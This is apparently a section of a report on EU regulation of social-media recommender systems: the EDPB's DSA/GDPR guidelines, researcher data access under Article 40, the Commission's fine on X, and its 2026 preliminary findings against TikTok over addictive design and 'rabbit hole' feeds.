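The European Data Protection Board, which brings together Europe's privacy regulators, adopted the final version of its *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2025) on 17 September 2026. The guidelines say that recommending particular content to someone may amount to an automated "decision" about them, notably when the consequences are serious. Under the GDPR, people subject to such decisions can ask for meaningful information about the logic involved, so a user might be able to ask what a feed rewards.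 But the board says only that this interpretation "cannot be excluded", so a platform would probably contest such a request.

Another part of the guidelines could help with the paired-account test. Very large platforms must offer a recommender that doesn't use profiling, and the board says they should stop profiling people while they use that recommender. If both accounts in a pair switched to it, their return habits should no longer affect what they are shown. Any remaining difference between the two feeds would have to come from something else, such as location or chance. The platform could still optimize the feed for retention, but only in the same way for everyone.

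The guidelines have no section on Article 40, so they don't settle how researchers should reconcile long individual histories with privacy law.

### Enforcement, ChatGPT and the British proposal

The Commission has so far enforced only the rule on public data. In December 2025 it issued the first fine under the DSA, charging X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers and partly over its blue checkmarks and advertising archive. *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40* (Marsh and Seiling, 2026) reports that Republicans on the US House Judiciary Committee published the decision in January and presented it as censorship, which is similar to how American officials have described work on disinformation.

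The Commission has also made preliminary findings against Meta and TikTok over access to public data. Bekavac and Mayer report that the Commission criticised the companies' burdensome procedures and incomplete or unreliable data. Both cases still appear to be open. In May 2026 the Commission listed the fine on X and commitments from the shopping site AliExpress as results of its enforcement, but it listed no final decision on Meta or TikTok.

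Article 40 applies only to services that the Commission has designated (European Commission, 2025). In August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT, classing it as a very large search engine because the DSA has no category for chatbots. Newly designated services have four months to comply, so ChatGPT's duties begin around December. Vetted researchers could then ask OpenAI for the results of tests like the one in April 2025 that tracked whether users returned daily. OpenAI might reply that the designation covers only ChatGPT's search functions. Researchers cannot use Article 40 to request data from companion apps such as Replika unless those apps become large enough and the Commission designates them.

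Britain, which is outside the EU, could adopt a different system. In September 2026 its taskforce proposed an independent body for this purpose. The body could accredit researchers, manage the data and provide secure access (Gardener, 2026, *Taskforce publishes final report on improving access to social media data*). Researchers would then deal with one organisation instead of applying to each platform separately.

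Boutopoulou gives a current example of why outsiders need usage data. In August, Meta agreed to default time limits and restrictions on late-night use for American teenagers as part of a legal settlement, and the British government expects similar protections. Without data on when teenagers open the apps, outsiders can't tell whether such limits reduce use or shift it to other hours.

### February 2026: addictive design

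The Commission opened formal proceedings against TikTok in February 2024. Two of its preliminary findings in 2026 concern the feed. A preliminary finding sets out the Commission's case, and the company can inspect the evidence and reply before any decision.

*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026), published by the European Commission on 6 February, covers endless scrolling, autoplay, notifications and the highly personalised recommender. The Commission argues that a constant supply of new videos puts users on "autopilot" and can lead to compulsive use. It considers TikTok's screen-time tools too easy to dismiss and its parental controls too demanding for parents. It wants TikTok to phase out endless scrolling, introduce effective breaks, including at night, and adapt the recommender.

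The Commission also says that TikTok's risk assessment disregarded important signs of compulsive use, including how often people open the app and how long minors spend on it at night. How often people open the app is closely related to retention, which TikTok's leaked internal document lists as a measure to optimize. The same figure could serve as both a target for engineers and a warning sign for risk assessors. This suggests that TikTok had the numbers it needed for its assessment, but it doesn't prove that the feed plans ahead.

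The Commission says it relied on TikTok's risk reports, internal data and documents, and answers to the Commission's questions, as well as published research and interviews with experts on subjects such as behavioural addiction. It doesn't mention an experiment showing that the design causes compulsive use.

*The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that TikTok called the findings a "categorically false and entirely meritless depiction of our platform". The company points to its safeguards for users aged 13 to 17. According to RTÉ, these include a default limit of 60 minutes a day and a guided meditation that interrupts the feed after 10pm. The disagreement is largely about whether such measures work, which TikTok could test by comparing teenagers with and without them.

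### November 2026: rabbit holes

The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* (6 November 2026) concerns the recommender itself. The Commission says that the more someone interacts with one kind of video, the more of it the feed shows, even when the videos are about sadness, isolation or body image. According to Bot Mutiny's *TikTok For You Feed Breaches DSA, EU Finds* (2026), the Commission objects that when someone repeatedly watches or likes such videos, TikTok treats this as "positive signs of interest".

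*EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* (Martin, 2026) reports that investigators obtained internal documents and data, and analysed about 20,000 videos with the help of psychologists, psychiatrists and specialists in system design. They chose videos that were legal and within TikTok's rules, such as "what I eat in a day" clips, because the alleged harm comes from repetition. One official said the testing "didn't really need access to the exact algorithm".

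The Commission concluded that TikTok's safeguards fail. It says the system for mixing up the feed, which TikTok calls "dispersion", is ineffective, refreshing the feed helps only briefly, and the "Not Interested" button stops working after a while. The finding about the button partly agrees with the cloned-account experiments by Kaplan and colleagues, in which using it greatly reduced the number of videos on a topic, but some accounts received more of them again once they resumed watching them. The Commission hasn't said whether its own test accounts resumed watching. It keeps its methods secret so that platforms can't adapt to them, which also prevents outsiders from repeating the tests.

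TikTok rejected the findings as "fundamentally inaccurate", according to Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' For You feed* (2026). But readers can check some of the Commission's criticism against the 2025 risk report that TikTok published, which Isola examined in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (2026). In the report, TikTok acknowledged that repeated viewing of permitted videos can harm well-being. It rated a broad group of risks, including this one, as medium-high before its safeguards and medium afterwards.

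The lower rating is based partly on how many videos TikTok removed for breaking its rules on suicide, self-harm and dangerous challenges. Dispersion applies to videos that don't break the rules, so the number of removals isn't evidence of whether dispersion works. Isola also notes that the report doesn't specify how much repetition TikTok tolerates. A better measure would be how often someone who has watched four videos on a sensitive theme receives a fifth, with and without dispersion.

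TikTok may already have such figures. Martin cites a Bloomberg report on an internal review, which found that TikTok had left a control group of about 10% of its users without changes meant to prevent repeated exposure. The group included a 16-year-old who took his own life in 2022. Comparing this group with other users could show whether the changes reduced repetition and whether they also made people return less. If TikTok had weakened a safeguard because of its effect on return visits, that would be strong evidence of selection for retention, but nothing published so far shows that it did.

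### Why the Commission need not prove a horizon

Article 34 of the DSA requires very large platforms to assess the risks from their design, including their recommenders. Article 35 requires them to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures to reduce those risks. Whether a platform has breached either article does not depend on what its recommender maximises or over what time horizon.

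Suppose a teenager watches ten dieting videos, and each of two feeds then shows 60 more that evening. The first, with a discount factor of γ = 0, repeats the subject because the teenager is likely to watch the next video. The second, with γ = 0.99, repeats it because it predicts that the series will bring the teenager back tomorrow. Both companies would be in breach if neither had properly assessed and reduced the risk. A third feed might plan months ahead and bring people back with football clips, but its company could still comply if it had dealt with the risk of compulsive use.

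Even if the Commission confirms its findings, they won't show an auditor whether TikTok's feed plans ahead. The rabbit-hole case describes a feed that responds to recent viewing, which a myopic system would also do. The addictive-design case is more closely related to retention, but it concerns the design's effects and what TikTok did about them.

Auditors can test some other DSA rules entirely from outside, without knowing why a platform chose a video, because those rules concern what appears on the screen. One such rule bans showing minors advertising based on profiling. *The DSA's Blind Spot* (Solarova, Jakubcik and colleagues, 2026) reports an audit that ran three pairs of TikTok sock puppets for ten days, each pair posing as a minor and an adult with the same interests. Among advertisements that creators had paid TikTok to promote, the audit found no sign of profiling for the minor accounts.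 Influencers' promotions did match those accounts' interests, but the ban doesn't cover them because nobody pays TikTok to show them.

Either case against TikTok could end in a fine of up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover. According to the Commission's February announcement, reprinted by IT-Online, the amount would depend on the nature, gravity, recurrence and duration of the breach. ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, doesn't publish its revenue, but it reportedly hoped for as much as $186 billion in 2025, which would make the maximum fine about $11 billion. Actual fines have been much smaller. The largest mentioned in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) is €550 million, for AliExpress's failures over illegal and unsafe goods. TikTok could avoid a fine by offering binding changes that the Commission accepts.

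The horizon may matter more when the Commission decides what TikTok has to change. According to Martin, the Commission wants recommendations to rely on what users explicitly ask for instead of signals such as viewing time. The KIDS Act, a law it proposed in September, would stop platforms from relying solely on engagement signals when they recommend content to children. Such rules would change which responses a feed counts, but not how a company decides to weight them. TikTok could rank videos by users' stated interests and still keep whichever version of that ranking brought the most people back after a month.
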